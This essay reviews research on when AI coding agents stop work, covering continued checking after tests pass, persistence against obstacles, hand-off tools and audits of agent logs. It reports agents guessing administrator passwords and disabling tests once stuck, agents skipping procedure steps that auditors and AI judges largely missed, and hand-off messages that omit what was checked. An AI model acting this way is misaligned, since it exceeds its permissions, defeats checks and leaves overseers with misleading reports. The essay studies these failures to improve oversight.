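Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, found a coding agent that kept working when it could reasonably have finished. This is not what we would expect if agents cut corners mainly to save effort. They gave agents real bugs from open-source projects and judged each repair with tests the agents never saw. After its own tests first passed, the model Qwen3.6-27B typically ran another 18 commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of those runs, it submitted the repair it had when its tests first passed.

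The researchers also asked the agent, at its first passing test, whether it wanted to submit. It chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, depending on the set of tasks. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, the repair already passed the hidden tests. When it continued, the agent mostly ignored the question and ran another check rather than deliberately declining to submit.

All this checking did not make the checks substantive. In 25% to 34% of the runs where the agent's own tests passed, the repair was still faulty, and the agent later fixed it in only 2% to 6%. Rerunning a test that can't reveal a fault is like repeating the antibiotic question to an anaesthetist who is answering from memory.

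Working past the first passing test was more useful in SWE-agent, a different program for running the same model, which includes a review step before submission. The extra work fixed 24 faulty repairs and broke 3 correct ones, although the runs cost 2.6 times as much. The study apparently put the question about submitting to only one fairly small model, with its extended reasoning switched off. Several other models in the study rarely got their own tests to pass, so their results gave little evidence either way.

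Agents also persist when they can't succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to 102 repair tasks and tested eight models on them. In one task, the agent had to edit a folder that only an administrator could change. When an obstacle required outside help, agents had seen enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled tests. Every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck.

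These findings count against the idea that agents are simply hasty. Training that rewards working code may explain them better. Rerunning the tests could reveal a problem and earn the reward, while opening the 37th file individually usually wouldn't. This is a guess. Chen and colleagues also point to training for completion as the cause, but they didn't vary the training.

There is direct evidence that training affects when an agent stops. Yang, Xue and colleagues trained Qwen on its own earlier runs, each cut off once its tests had passed twice on the same repair. Over six rounds of training with different random starting points, the cost fell by an average of 30%. The share of bugs fixed fell by 1.2 percentage points, though the true loss could be zero or larger than that. When they cut the runs off at random earlier points instead, the agent learned to give up and fixed only 2.2% of the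 bugs. A written instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed reduced the cost by only 8.4%. The agent evidently learned when to stop from the examples it was given, whether they were good or bad. Nobody has shown that agents learn to overstate their checks in the same way.

### Conditions that might carry over

There is no evidence yet that shorter lists help agents. Airline crews took shortcuts through long checklists partly because the lists were tedious, and tedium may not affect an agent. In Shin's tasks, compliance ranged from 0% to 97% for different single procedures, so a short list does not ensure compliance. A long list could still hurt by crowding out other instructions. Testing this would require giving the same agent the same essential items in a 5-item list and a 40-item list.

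**Stated reasons.** Nobody seems to have tested stated reasons on agents either. People who understand why an item is on the checklist may care more about it, and they can also tell when a literal answer misses the point. Only the second benefit has an obvious counterpart in agents. An agent told to "run all tests because the last release broke the payment page" has learned which failure matters, even if it has nothing like commitment. This is different from telling agents to write down their own reasons, which Shin found they nearly always do.

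Agents need a different mechanism for making time to check. A surgical team can wait until the anaesthetist is free, but an agent has no competing task while it reads a file. Its closest equivalent to time is the number of steps and the amount of text it can use. More steps don't necessarily help, since Qwen usually submitted the same repair it had when its tests first passed. The human advice to check after the last relevant change applies directly to agents.

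**Permission to report unfinished work.** A hospital that allows a nurse to stop an operation is trying to reduce her fear of the consequences. For agents, permission seems to work by giving them a clear action to take. Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for handing the task to a person, instructions on when to use it, and a form for describing the obstacle. When agents faced an obstacle that required outside help, the share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share in which agents tried something unsafe after they had enough evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

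The agents could already finish by marking their work as unverified, so that option alone had not been enough. The study doesn't show whether the tool, the instructions or the form caused the effect, which varied greatly between models. Kimi K2.5 reached the limit much less often, while the smaller of two Qwen3-Coder models used the tool in only 19.7% of runs with such an obstacle. That model seldom reached the limit anyway, because it usually ended by marking its work as unverified.

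In a separate experiment on other tasks, the researchers added an automatic reminder that appeared once the agent had seen enough evidence of an obstacle. The same Qwen model then asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%. Once the researchers had removed the obstacle for agents that asked, the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Permission had a drawback, because in ten runs with the tool, the agent gave up on temporary faults that would have cleared if it had tried again. Nearly all of the agents' messages identified the obstacle, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had finished or checked, which is what a user most needs to know. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated the messages without being told which model had written each one. It judged its own messages sufficient more often than any other model's, which could be because they were better or because it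 preferred its own style.

**Independence.** The main requirement, that the checker doesn't start from the first worker's answer, applies directly to agents. A second session of the same model can find gaps the first left, as Sion and April's small experiment suggests. But it may also share the first session's tendencies, such as continuing to work on finished repairs. Yang, Xue and colleagues gave a fresh session of Qwen the bug report, the repair and the test output, and asked whether to submit. Although it had separate information from the first session, it still chose more work over submitting for 160 of the 272 repairs that already passed the hidden tests.

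**Gates** carry over directly to agents, because a gate depends on the state of the work and not on the worker's reasons. They also have the same weakness as in human organisations. In Shin's masking task, a developer could block the analysis tool until the agent had run the masking step. Agents could then no longer skip the step, but the gate would not detect a name the masking had missed. Removing a shortcut is less dependable than a gate, since Llama left most of the files unread even without the batch tool.

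Auditors who read the log can detect skipped steps at least as well in agents as in people. Shin had nine people classify 29 sessions from the agents' text alone. The agent had followed the procedure in 15 of them, and the majority of raters recognised none of the 15. AI judges were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. By contrast, automatic scoring of the logs agreed with a human reference at least 95% of the time.

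Shin uses a second theorem to argue that no reader could ever reliably detect the gap from text. The proof assumes that the text contains no information about the part of the agent's behaviour in question, but real reports may contain some. If an agent quotes a distinctive line from each of the 50 files, for example, it must at least have received those lines.

Audits influence people partly because people expect to be audited again. An agent doesn't normally remember last week's audit, so someone has to act on the findings by changing the instructions, retraining the model or sending the work back. Sending it back can be quick, as Shin's 30 successful corrections show.

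### Where agents have an advantage

An auditor can read an agent's complete transcript, while a hospital auditor often has only a ticked form. The transcript can show that a file's contents reached the agent, but not that the agent examined them properly. An observer in an operating room has the same difficulty with an anaesthetist who glances at a chart.

An agent can also easily repeat a check, but as with two human checkers, this helps only if it misses different things each time. Suppose a program contains 100 faults and an agent finds 60 of them in each review. Three reviews will find about 94 if every fault has a 60% chance of being found each time, but only 60 if the agent always finds the same ones.

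*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure that reflects this distinction. The paper adapts ideas about reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and scores how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. If each fault counts as a task, the first agent would score 0.04 and the second would score 1. Consistency is usually desirable, but in this example the perfectly consistent agent gains nothing from repeating the check. A measure like this can carry over from aviation without the second premise, because it describes results and requires no assumptions about their causes.

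The greatest advantage may be that researchers can test the second premise directly with agents, whereas surgeons can't repeat an operation on the same patient with a different checklist. Yang, Xue and colleagues replayed recorded runs to see what would have happened if the agent had stopped earlier. They estimated that this method would need 56 tasks to detect a change of two percentage points in the rate of successful repairs, while comparing separate runs would need 1,184.

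Replay works only for rules that end a run or choose an earlier version of the work. A new instruction changes what the agent does next, so researchers need fresh runs to test it. They could still give the same agent the same planted faults hundreds of times, with and without a stated reason for each check, and count how many faults it finds.
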